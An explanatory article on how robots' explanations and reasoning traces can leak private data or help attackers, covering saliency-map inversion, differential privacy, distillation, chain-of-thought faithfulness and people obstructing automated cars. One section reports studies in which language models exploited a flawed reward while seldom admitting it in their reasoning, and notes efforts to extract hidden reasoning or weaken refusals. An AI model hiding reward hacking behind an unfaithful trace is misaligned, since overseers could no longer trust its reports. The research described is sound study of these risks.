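In a test of the emotion service with 115 people, an attacker who had saliency maps as well as the service's answer identified people correctly up to 33 times as often as with the answer alone. For a service that recognised celebrities, it was up to 2.4 times as often. The first figure is so large partly because knowing someone's emotion barely helps to identify them. If the attacker started at chance, or 1 in 115, a 33-fold improvement would mean identifying about 29% of the faces.

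Withholding the maps reduced the risk but did not remove it. Zhao and colleagues also trained their own model to imitate the service, used it to estimate the missing maps, and still improved identification by up to 2.15 times.

These results also make it hard to rank explanations from safe to dangerous. Raw gradients are especially useful for copying a model, but they revealed less about the faces than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's heat map is coarse and smooth, only 16 × 16 for the emotion service, and is easier for people to read. The most revealing maps multiplied the gradient by the image itself, which left much of the photograph in the explanation.

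Explanations of numerical data can be inverted too. Shapley values divide a model's score among its inputs. In a linear model with independent inputs, each value is the weight multiplied by the input's distance from its average:

Shapley value = weight × (input − average input)

Suppose an operator's dashboard shows that an obstacle's distance changed the delivery robot's score by −4. If the model's weight for distance is −2 per metre and the average distance is 3 metres, the obstacle was 3 + (−4 ÷ −2) = 5 metres away. An attacker who has extracted the model can recover inputs that the dashboard never shows. With more complex models, the attacker can only estimate the inputs, but according to Oksuz and colleagues, Luo and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

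### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect a program's output. The program adds randomness so that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible outputs S:

P(output in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | D′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The definition limits membership inference because the attacker has to tell D from D′. The share of members they identify can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members they wrongly flag. With ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can identify at most 0.27% of members, compared with the 2.2% to 3.7% that Liu and colleagues achieved.

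If a developer trains a model with differential privacy, any explanation computed only from that model has the same protection. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) instead describes a method that adds randomness when producing explanations, which also protects any private data used to compute them. Each new explanation normally uses part of a fixed privacy budget, so the method reuses earlier explanations to make the budget last longer.

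Differential privacy lowers accuracy and makes explanations worse, by amounts that depend on ε, the data and the model. According to Oksuz and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found that private training weakened their attack but could substantially damage both the model's classifications and its explanations. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* found that stronger privacy in the underlying model made explanations worse. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) concludes that widely used explanation methods do not work with privately trained models, and proposes training the model normally and adding noise to the heat map.

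Differential privacy for training data does not prevent model copying, nor does it protect the person in Zhao and colleagues' attack, whose photograph was never part of that data. Adding noise to the explanations themselves can sometimes help. Ezzeddine and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, found that attackers given private counterfactuals extracted the model little better than attackers given none.

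A home robot may contribute many images of the same house to a training set, but the usual differential privacy guarantee covers only one record. If ε is 0.1 per image and 100 images show one home, the limit for the whole home is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is practically no protection. The developer would have to treat everything from one household as a single record, which requires more noise.

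An observer can also average out the noise if the screen adds fresh noise to the heat map at each refresh. Averaging 100 frames of a motionless scene reduces independent noise to a tenth, and a screen that updates ten times a second shows 100 frames in ten seconds. Reusing the same noise until the scene changes would prevent this.

### From software to a robot's screen

A picture of an explanation contains less information than the numbers behind it. A 16 × 16 heat map in 256 colours carries at most 2,048 bits, while the full gradient of a 128 × 128 greyscale image, stored as 32-bit numbers, takes up 524,288 bits. Many saliency maps also omit the sign of each gradient value and rescale the colours for every image. For a linear model, an attacker would then learn which weights are large relative to the others, but would still have to work out their signs and true scale.

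Physical queries are also slow. The 2.5 million queries that MEGEX needed would take about 14 years at the pace of Wang and colleagues' drives past altered signs. Filming the screen while the robot works would collect readings much faster, but successive frames are nearly identical, and the attacker would need to know exactly what the robot's camera saw. Someone who owns the robot and can feed images into its computer avoids most of these limits, but for everyone else, copying a large perception model from the robot's screen looks impractical.

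Membership inference is also harder than it may sound, because the attacker needs the specific record being tested. A burglar would need the frame the robot recorded from near the floor, and an estate agent's photograph of the same living room would not be enough. Residents who can download their own robot's recordings could use the attack to check whether the manufacturer had trained on those recordings without permission.

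Inversion may need only one stored explanation, rather than a long series of queries to the victim's robot. It is a danger when a company deletes or blurs its recordings to protect people's privacy but keeps the heat maps in its logs. If a heat map is drawn over the camera image, the image is already visible and an attacker has nothing to rebuild. Zhao and colleagues worked with tightly cropped faces and small networks, so their success rates may not apply to a cluttered kitchen. Still, a company that deletes the images should not assume that the remaining heat maps are anonymous.

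Example-based explanations pose the most direct risk because they can expose training data without any attack. If a robot vacuum explained why it avoided a cable by showing its owner the training images that most influenced the decision, it might reveal the floors of strangers' homes. The manufacturer could show photographs of staged rooms instead, but those would not be the images that influenced the decision unless it had also trained the model on them.

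## What does a robot reveal when it shows its reasoning in words?

Some robots now write a reasoning trace before they move. Anyone who can read can use that trace, whereas copying a model from its gradients takes mathematics and many queries.

### How a robot comes to write out its reasoning

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. The resulting model produces movements much as a chatbot produces sentences, one token (a small unit of output) at a time. OpenVLA, an open-source model, uses seven tokens for each step of a robot arm's movement.

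In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA to write text before those seven tokens. The model restates the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask and names a direction to move in. It then gives the gripper's position in the camera image, and the name and position of every object. This raised the output from 7 to 350 tokens per step. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the text can influence the movement.

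The team added the text mainly to improve performance. They ran 314 trials per model with a real arm. From a familiar camera angle, the model with reasoning succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for the same model trained on the same robot data without reasoning. From an unfamiliar angle, the figures were 64% and 30%. These gains give a robot maker worried about attackers a good reason to keep the reasoning and restrict who sees it.

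In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, a reasoning model plans the task and talks to people, and an action model moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version in November 2026. This version divides the work the same way, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, and only Google's robotics partners can use it, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026).

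An earlier technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), includes examples of the traces. In that version, both models can reason in words. As a humanoid packed a bag, its action model generated "pick up the purple water bottle from the table with your right hand", followed by a description of how each arm would move. When the bottle slipped and landed near the other hand, the model switched to the left hand in its next trace.

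### Packing a suitcase

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* uses a household request to explain how the two models work together. Someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London:

1. The reasoning model takes in the request and the view of the room. With the user's permission, it also opens a travel itinerary and a weather forecast.
2. It writes a plan with steps such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
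3. The action model divides each step into parts that take a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
4. It may divide these again into simple motions, such as moving the gripper left or closing it, before it sends commands to the motors.

The invented lines in the table below show what a screen could disclose if it displayed all of this reasoning. The weight limit comes from a safety instruction in the same report that tells a robot not to lift anything over 20 kg.

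| Text on the screen | What it discloses | How someone could use it |
|---|---|---|
| "I have been told never to open the study, so I will look in the bedroom." | A hidden instruction | To guess where the valuables are |
| "Both residents fly on Friday and return on Tuesday." | Facts about residents | To choose when to break in |
| "The dark item could be a jacket or a bag. I am not sure." | Uncertainty | To find objects that confuse the robot |
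| "If the case weighs more than 20 kg, I must not lift it." | A condition for refusing | To stop the robot by adding weight |
| "Next, I will reach into the wardrobe with my left arm." | The next move | To get in its way |

These disclosures add different amounts to what an observer already knows. Someone standing in the bedroom will see the arm move a moment later, so the last line gives them only a short warning. They can't see the itinerary, and its dates remain useful to a burglar who reads the trace in a log that evening.

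What a robot's reasoning trace exposes depends on the request. One of the test tasks in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* involves a nut allergy, so the trace could mention a resident's health. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* describes a robot that looks up local recycling rules before it sorts the rubbish. A trace that included the search could reveal which town the robot is in.

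Newer safety features may add to what a reasoning trace reveals about refusals. Google DeepMind tests whether its reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The model can also stop the robot when someone comes too close. People nearby benefit from knowing that the robot will stop for them, but few need to know the exact distance.

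The evidence that reasoning traces leak private data comes from software, not robots. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models acting as personal assistants with access to private data in *Leaky Thoughts*. Longer reasoning made the models more cautious in their final answers but put more private data into the traces. A robot that never mentions a user's itinerary aloud could therefore still display it on a screen.

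Researchers have also used chatbots' visible safety reasoning to weaken their refusals. Google DeepMind has tested how well robot systems resist disguised unsafe requests, but the published scores don't measure whether seeing a reasoning trace would help an attacker. The company's figures for the latest system also differ between news reports, with Infobae reporting that it resisted 99.5% of the requests and UA.News reporting 98.8%.

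### Can a competitor train on the traces?

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. If those outputs include reasoning traces, the new model can learn from the intermediate steps as well as the answers. It learns some of the original's skills, but distillation doesn't recover the original's weights, unlike the gradient attacks described earlier.

A small number of reasoning traces can be enough to improve another model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with reasoning traces and answers from a Google model. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. However, the open model already had considerable mathematical ability, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the traces from that of the answers.

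Zawalski and colleagues trained one version of their robot model to write about subtasks but leave out movements and positions. Their results suggest which parts of a robot's reasoning trace would be most valuable to a competitor.

| Text before each movement | Success, familiar angle | Success, unfamiliar angle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 30% |
| Subtasks only | 48% | 48% |
| Subtasks, movements and positions | 66% | 64% |

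Reasoning about subtasks accounted for only 4 of the 22 percentage points gained when the angle was familiar, but 18 of the 34 gained when it was unfamiliar. A screen that showed the subtasks without the coordinates would give a user the most readable part of the trace but leave out much of what helped in training.

But a competitor may not need to copy another robot's reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues used existing AI models to write reasoning for a public set of robot recordings, covering more than 2.5 million steps in seven days. The recordings came from 60,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm. A competitor who copied text from a robot's screen would still need the matching camera images and movements, which are harder to collect. Distillation, or training a rival model on the displayed text, therefore looks like a smaller threat for this kind of robot than for a chatbot,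 whose product is text.

### What developers show and why

Developers of chatbots have made different choices about showing traces, and some have changed their policy.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 with full reasoning traces and a licence that allows distillation. The company said it wanted to support the research community.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed the full reasoning traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In *Claude's extended thinking*, it argued that visible reasoning helps users check and trust answers and helps researchers look for signs of deception. It also warned that attackers might use the traces to plan better ways around the model's safeguards. Three months later, in *Introducing Claude 4*, it announced that a smaller model would summarise long traces. It said that only about 5% of traces needed summarising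 and that the rest were short enough to show in full. In its developer documentation, it gave preventing misuse as a reason for the summaries.

OpenAI decided in 2024 not to show the raw traces of its o1 model, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025 it released the gpt-oss models, whose traces anyone running them can read, but *Introducing gpt-oss* advised developers not to show the traces directly to users because they could contain false or harmful content, or information that the model had instructions to leave out of its answer. The suitcase example carries this last risk because the household has given the robot a private rule about the study.

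According to its 2025 documentation, Google offered developers summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning. Google DeepMind (2025) also advertised a robot action model that thinks before it acts and shows its process. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, these reasoning traces let people predict the robot's next steps, which improves trust and safety. The paper doesn't discuss whether attackers could make the same predictions.

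Hiding the original trace doesn't fully prevent distillation. In February 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of the prompts were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Developers can train a model on such an explanation even if it differs from the original trace.

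A summary also protects only the information it leaves out. "Packing for your trip from Friday to Tuesday" is much shorter than the full trace, but it still gives a burglar the dates of the trip.

### Does the trace give the real reason?

A trace is faithful if it states what led to the answer or action. Researchers have no independent record of the model's true reasons, so they test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

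Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with two chatbots in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then counted how often the trace acknowledged it:

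faithfulness = switches where the trace mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

The score was also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25% across six kinds of hint, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 39%.

In a second experiment, the team trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their traces.

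Despite these results, most of a trace may still be true. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was too hard to use without working through it, the models nearly always worked through it in the trace. A robot's plan for a long task may therefore be more faithful than its stated reason for a sudden stop.

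There is less evidence from robots, and it covers a narrower question. Zawalski and colleagues tested whether changing the trace changes what the robot does. On their hardest tasks, the robot succeeded in 32% of attempts without help. They then let a person interrupt once per attempt with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to match, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. The success rate rose by 48%, which apparently means percentage points. Two models without traces benefited less from similar corrections given through their instructions.

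The text does influence the movement, so anyone who could edit the trace might be able to redirect the robot. But the test doesn't show that an unedited trace includes every cause of a movement. The model also uses the camera image to choose movements, so a shadow could affect the arm without appearing in the text. Zawalski and colleagues warn that the robot could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that traces and actions often matched. In one failure, the trace showed that the model had mistaken a hammer for a screwdriver, which explained why the arm reached for the wrong tool.

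Developers have also tried to make robots' movements match their written reasoning more closely. *Mind to Hand* (2025), by the robot maker Astribot, describes a model called Lumo-1 that received extra training for this purpose. If this works, both users and attackers will be able to rely more on the text.

An unfaithful trace can mislead both groups. Suppose a delivery robot stops because of a shadow, but its screen reads "Stopping for a pedestrian". The owner may not discover the fault in the robot's vision. A thief who wants to stop the robot may waste time on a cardboard figure, not knowing that a shadow would work.

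A reasoning trace can leak private information even when it misstates why the robot acted. A robot packing a suitcase might choose the rain jacket because it is nearest, but write that it chose the jacket because of the forecast for Friday's flight. A burglar who read that false explanation would still learn the date of the flight.

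## Can people exploit a robot that announces what it will do?

Someone who wants to delay a robot or push in ahead of it often only has to stand in its way, whereas a burglar who learns a family's travel dates from a robot's reasoning still needs the skill to break into the house. An external display could help such people by showing that a vehicle will give way or that a computer is driving. But a cautious machine gives way whether or not it announces this, so it is hard to tell how much the display helps them.

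### Crosswalk chicken

In the game of chicken, two players head towards each other, each hoping the other will give way. If neither does, both lose far more than they would have by yielding. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied this kind of game theory to pedestrians and automated cars. In his model, the pedestrian gave way to a human driver but crossed first when a computer was driving. He explained to his university, UC Santa Cruz, that the pedestrian knows the automated car will obey the law and won't be drunk or distracted.

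Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit costs 100. If p is the chance that the car fails to yield, then:

value of crossing = (1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

A pedestrian can expect to gain from crossing only if p is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. A pedestrian who thinks 5% of cars would fail to stop expects to lose about 4 by stepping out, so they wait. If they believe an automated car fails to stop only once in 1,000 encounters, they expect to gain about 0.9, so they cross.

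Now suppose the pedestrian can't tell who is driving and starts from the 5% estimate, but the car has an "I am yielding" sign. The sign lights up for 99% of the cars that are going to yield and, by mistake, for 1% of those that aren't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car with a lit sign fails to yield is:

(0.05 × 0.01) ÷ (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

That is about 1 in 1,900, so crossing is now worth the risk. A less reliable sign would also be enough, because with these numbers it only has to be about 5.3 times as likely to light up for a car that will yield as for one that won't. If the sign stays unlit, the chance of failure rises to about 84%, so an honest sign that nobody has hacked also warns people when to stay on the kerb.

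A display can enable exploitation only if the viewer would otherwise have had enough doubt to hold back. The sign changes the estimate of a pedestrian who already trusts automated cars to stop 999 times in 1,000, but that pedestrian would have crossed anyway.

According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball assumes that people can identify automated cars, which is difficult while those cars share the road with ordinary ones. During that time, pedestrians may wait until they are sure that a car has seen them. A "self-driving" label would remove doubt about whether a car is automated, and a pair of "I see you" eyes would remove doubt about whether it has seen them.

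The label is probably more useful to a bully than the yielding sign. The sign shows that the car has already decided to yield, and its designers intend people to cross in response. A bully wants to know what the car would do if they stepped out when it wasn't planning to stop. They could test each car by putting one foot in the road and watching whether the sign lights up, but the label suggests the answer for every encounter without a test.

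Millard-Ball's model suggests that pedestrians could act with impunity around automated cars, an outcome he did not see as wholly bad. UC Santa Cruz reports that it might encourage neighbourhoods built around walking, but might also slow the cars so much that fewer people want them. The model describes what a calculating pedestrian would do, so experiments are needed to test whether people actually behave this way.

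### Do people treat automated cars worse?

In a survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, drivers reported a greater intention overall to bully automated cars than human drivers. The 998 participants, about half of them in China and half in South Korea, rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to do something aggressive in each of 11 traffic situations. One group read about situations involving other human drivers, and the other read about situations involving automated cars.

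"Bullying" here includes fairly mild behaviour, such as overtaking a slow car on the right. People who disliked automated cars were hardly more inclined to bully them. The correlation between attitude and intention was −0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a lecture on this research, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022), lead researcher Liu suggested that people may see bullying a machine as less risky and less immoral. A later survey of 956 people, *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, gives this some support. Participants watched a video of a car braking repeatedly in front of another, and judged this less harshly when the car behind was automated, but only if the questions reminded them which kind of car it was. In another of his surveys, Liu found no difference in how polite drivers intended to be to automated and ordinary cars.

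These are stated intentions, and people may behave differently when a real car is approaching. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) tested 18 drivers on a quiet, straight road in the Netherlands. The drivers used their own cars and met a test car that either looked ordinary or had a fake lidar on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker on the side. When the car was made to look self-driving, its professional driver kept his hands low on the wheel, but he drove in a similar way in both conditions.

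As the test car approached a junction at 40 km/h, each participant lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. When the car looked automated, participants accepted significantly smaller gaps and, after overtaking it, pulled in closer to its front bumper. Favourable information about how the automated car behaved led them to interact with it more closely. This fits Millard-Ball's view that people exploit the machine because they are confident in it.

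However, the sample was small, and the researchers had shown participants pictures of both guises beforehand so that they could tell them apart. Participants also indicated gaps with a hand signal, so bold choices carried no risk of collision. Soni and colleagues cite a simulation study by Fuest and colleagues (2020) that found no difference in driving when an automated car was made recognisable.

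### A marked car on the motorway

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test for the U.S. road safety agency. In 2019, researchers made 48 trips on motorways in Maryland in a Cadillac, with a researcher always at the wheel. On 16 trips the car looked ordinary. On the other 32 it had "self-driving" signs, a pod of equipment on the roof and an illuminated panel at the back that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". The drivers around it did not know they were in a study.

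| Behaviour of other drivers | No signs | Signs, "OFF" | Signs, "ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the car for over 2 seconds while passing | 2.9% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Moved a lane further away while passing | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Tailgated (under 1 second behind for at least 20 seconds) | 11.1% | 14.1% | 10.2% |
| Cut in (under 0.6 seconds ahead) | 11.8% | 12.7% | 14.3% |

The percentages come from the study's counts, and each row has its own denominator. For example, the cut-in figures are percentages of the vehicles that moved into the lane ahead.

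The signs clearly drew attention, and more drivers moved away from the marked car. But neither tailgating nor cutting in differed significantly between the marked and unmarked cars. A small effect is still possible. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% range for the change in tailgating from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 4.

The comparison between "ON" and "OFF" is especially useful because the car otherwise looked the same. Drivers tailgated less when the panel read "ON" (p = 0.022), the opposite of what a bullying theory predicts. But this is weak evidence that the panel protected the car, because tailgating did not differ significantly across the six combinations of signs and driving style, and the rate with "ON" was close to the rate with no signs.

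A motorway may also be a poor place to look for bullying, because drivers gain less by cutting in than by pulling out at a junction, where they avoid a wait. In 2019, most Maryland drivers had probably never encountered an automated car, so they would not have known how readily one gives way.

### Lamps that show a computer is driving

The Maryland test is the closest field evidence on a kind of lamp Mercedes-Benz has developed. Mercedes-Benz (2023) announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lights in the front and rear lamps and door mirrors that show when its Drive Pilot system is in control. Drive Pilot can drive on some motorways without the driver watching the road. According to Motor1, the California permit covered test cars for an initial two years, while Nevada's extended to production cars of model year 2026.

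The argument for the lamps is that other people need to know whether a person or the system is driving. A police officer who sees someone reading at the wheel could tell whether the system was on. A driver behind could expect the car to keep strictly to the speed limit. Mercedes-Benz chose turquoise because people recognise it quickly, and reports that it did better than other colours in studies with test subjects.

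Discover reported that Volvo planned to leave its first 100 test cars in London unmarked because an executive was "pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked". In 2019, an Uber official said drivers followed the company's test cars closely and ignored their right of way at four-way stops, according to Gizmodo. He thought people felt free to be aggressive because the cars would allow it. However, he didn't compare this with how people drive around ordinary cars, and some of these drivers may treat all cars the same way.

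Experts are more divided than the public over whether self-driving cars should be labelled. HERE, a mapping company, describes a public survey in which only 4% of people opposed making it clear when a car is driving itself. In a shorter survey of experts, nearly half favoured identifying such cars and almost a third opposed it.

How much a lamp reveals depends on the car. A Mercedes with Drive Pilot looks like any other Mercedes and has a person in the driver's seat, so the lamp may be the only sign that a computer is in control. If an observer thought human and computer control equally likely, the lamp would provide one bit of information. The same lamp on a Waymo would provide almost none, because anyone can see the roof sensors and the empty driver's seat.

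### Standing in the way

People began obstructing robots well before they encountered robotaxis. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues observed children around a robot in a Japanese shopping centre. Many persistently blocked its path, some insulted it, and a few kicked or punched it. To help the robot get away, the researchers built a statistical model of when this happened and combined it with a simulator of how pedestrians move. This changed where the robot went but left what it showed unchanged. The children didn't need a display to learn that the robot stopped for them, because they could find out by standing in front of it.

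Adults have learned the same about robotaxis. In San Francisco in January 2026, a man kept a Waymo from moving for six minutes while he punched its windows and shouted at the three passengers for "giving money to a robot". SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report, attributes such incidents to software that stops the car from moving when someone is too close. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and did not drive the car remotely, and the car left by itself once the man had stepped far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors.

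A series of attacks in Denver was more methodical. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that police and the company linked one man to at least 30 attacks after the service opened there in September 2026. According to the police report, he stopped his own car in front of a Waymo, put orange cones around it so that it couldn't move, and threw eggs at it. He was deliberately exploiting the car's caution, as others had before him. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes people immobilising Waymos with a traffic cone.

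Delivery robots have the same weakness. Avride, whose robots started work in Philadelphia in March 2026, told Fox News that people often "test" a new robot by stepping in front of it. The robot usually stops and waits until they leave, according to Fox News' *MAN VS MACHINE*, and Avride said most people lose interest within a minute or so. Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, said in an interview in HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass* that she would sometimes block a robot for 10 or 15 minutes, moving when it moved, to protest against the loss of delivery jobs and the robots' cameras. Police arrested her in October 2026 for disorderly conduct.

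Not every attack on a robot exploits its caution. In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo in East Hollywood and tore parts from its roof. International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic* could not establish why. People also vandalise parked cars, which do not signal what they will do. News reports give no reliable rate of attacks, because they seldom cover uneventful deliveries. An analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* said that roughly 5,000 delivery robots were working in the United States, mostly without incident.

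### Was the display to blame?

A bully could infer that a robot will give way from its visible lack of a driver, its reputation for caution, or its displayed intention. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would have to send the same driverless vehicle past comparable groups of people, driving the same way each time, with the display sometimes on and sometimes off.

None of the studies above tested a display of what the car was about to do. Liu and colleagues told participants in words which cars were automated, and Soni and colleagues used a sticker and a fake sensor. Their results suggest that knowing a car is automated can be enough to make people bolder. The Maryland study did use a state display, a panel that changed while the car's appearance stayed the same, but it showed only who was supposedly driving, not whether the car would yield. With that panel, cutting in did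 not rise significantly, and tailgating fell slightly.

The street incidents also suggest that people exploited the cars' caution more than their displays. Waymo's roof sign can signal that a car is yielding, but the man in San Francisco did not need it because the car stayed still while he stood beside it. The Denver attacker only needed to know that the cars would not drive over cones. Both methods would still have worked with every external display switched off, but pedestrians would have lost a signal that helps them judge whether it is safe to cross. Planning that hides a robot's goal would not have helped either, because neither man needed to know where the car was going.

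Displays can also help the robot. Serve Robotics gave its delivery robots round white eyes and human names to make them look harmless, and its chief executive told The Business Times that vandalism was "very top of mind" in the design. According to Jacobs in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate*, the robots also turn slightly before they move off to signal their direction. People have attacked Serve's robots anyway, and without a comparison to plainer ones, we cannot tell whether the eyes reduced attacks or made the robots more tempting to tease.

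A display is riskier when it reveals something that an onlooker can't see or easily test. The turquoise lamp does this on a car that looks ordinary. A delivery robot could do so by displaying "Path blocked, calling operator in 60 seconds", from which a thief would learn how long they had. Displaying "Operator watching" might instead deter the thief.

Making the robot less predictable would be a poor defence. In the worked example, a car could discourage people from stepping out only if they believed that it failed to yield more than about 1% of the time, and no responsible company could let its cars fail that often. The alternative is to deter people in some other way, such as with a penalty. If the car fails to yield once in 1,000 encounters, crossing is worth about 0.9, so a penalty worth 10 would cancel the gain if offenders expected to receive it at least 9% of the time. Robotaxis record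 what happens around them, which should help to identify offenders, but those offenders may still go unpunished. In Denver, the district attorney's office initially declined to bring criminal charges because the eggs had caused no permanent damage.

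## Can a robot's goal be clear to its users but hidden from an adversary?

Hiding a robot's destination can hinder a thief who wants to know which room a parcel is going to, though it won't stop someone who stands in the robot's way. But the robot's users often want to know the destination too. Researchers in automated planning, the study of how machines choose sequences of actions, treat showing a goal and hiding it as inverse problems. In both cases, the robot's software works out what an observer would infer from each possible plan, then picks one that makes the goal easy for a user to infer or hard for an adversary to infer.

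### Explicable, predictable and legible plans

Planning researchers had used several overlapping terms for behaviour that people can interpret. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separated three of them:

- Explicability is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, when the observer knows the goal. A robot that drives straight to the lift is explicable. If it takes a longer way round because its arm might hit a wall, the route looks wrong to anyone who doesn't know about the arm.
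- Predictability is how far the observer can narrow down the robot's plan, again when they know the goal. If two equally short corridors lead to the lift, either would be explicable, but nobody can predict which one the robot will take until it turns.
- Legibility concerns the goal itself, which the observer doesn't know. A robot facing three doors is legible if it moves to the left early on its way to the left-hand door. If it drives down the middle of the hall first, all three doors remain plausible.

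A plan can have one of these properties without another. For example, a robot that turns into a long corridor with no side exits is predictable from then on, even though the observer expected a shorter route.

Goal obfuscation is the inverse of legibility, and plan obfuscation is the inverse of predictability. Hiding a robot's goal doesn't necessarily hide its plan, or vice versa. For example, an observer may know that a robot is going to the pharmacy without knowing which corridor it will use.

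### Which rooms are still possible?

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) measures how clear or hidden a robot's goal is by counting the goals that fit what an observer sees. The observer has a list of candidate goals and knows what the robot can do, but can't tell some of its actions apart. When the plan ends, the observer keeps every goal that fits, even if the robot would have taken a roundabout route to it. A plan is j-legible if at most j goals fit, and k-ambiguous if at least k do.

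Suppose a hospital robot starts in a lobby between two wings. Rooms 1 and 2 face each other 30 metres into the east wing, and Room 3 is 20 metres into the west wing. The robot makes one delivery of medicine, to Room 3, and then returns to the lobby. A thief in the lobby can see which wing the robot enters but not what it does there. A nurse's tablet shows the wing, but not the room, where the robot's locked compartment opened.

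| Route | What the thief sees | Rooms possible for the thief | Rooms possible for the nurse | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | West | 3 | 3 | 40 m |
| Through both wings | East, then west | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 100 m |

The direct route reveals the room to both the nurse and the thief. The longer route is 3-ambiguous for the thief and still 1-legible for the nurse, but it adds 60 metres. The robot also has to pause in the east wing for as long as a delivery takes. Otherwise, a thief who timed the robot could rule out Rooms 1 and 2.

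Suppose a screen on the front of the robot reads "Delivering to Room 3". The thief reads it in the lobby and learns the destination whichever route the robot takes, so the 60-metre detour no longer hides it. If the three rooms were equally likely, the screen removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of uncertainty on the longer route. On the direct route, the thief only learns the destination a few seconds before the robot's turn to the west would have revealed it. A screen that looks harmless on an ordinary robot can therefore defeat a route chosen to hide the robot's goal.

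Software tests by Kulkarni and colleagues also show that hiding a goal can lengthen a plan. In block-stacking problems, plans that left all five candidate goals open produced 9.3 observations on average, compared with 6.9 for legible plans, which narrowed the goals to three or fewer. In storage problems the figures were 7.8 and 5.3, but in a third set they were almost equal. The comparison is rough because the planner couldn't solve some of the legible versions. In one example, the planner completed its real task in six moves, then used six more to shuffle blocks and disguise its goal.

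### If the thief knows how the robot plans

Counting the possible rooms can give a false sense of safety. Suppose the hospital requires every delivery to leave the thief with at least two possible rooms. Direct trips to the east wing already do that, so the planner adds the detour only for Room 3. A thief who has worked this out knows that any robot visiting both wings is going to Room 3, even though its route is consistent with all three rooms.

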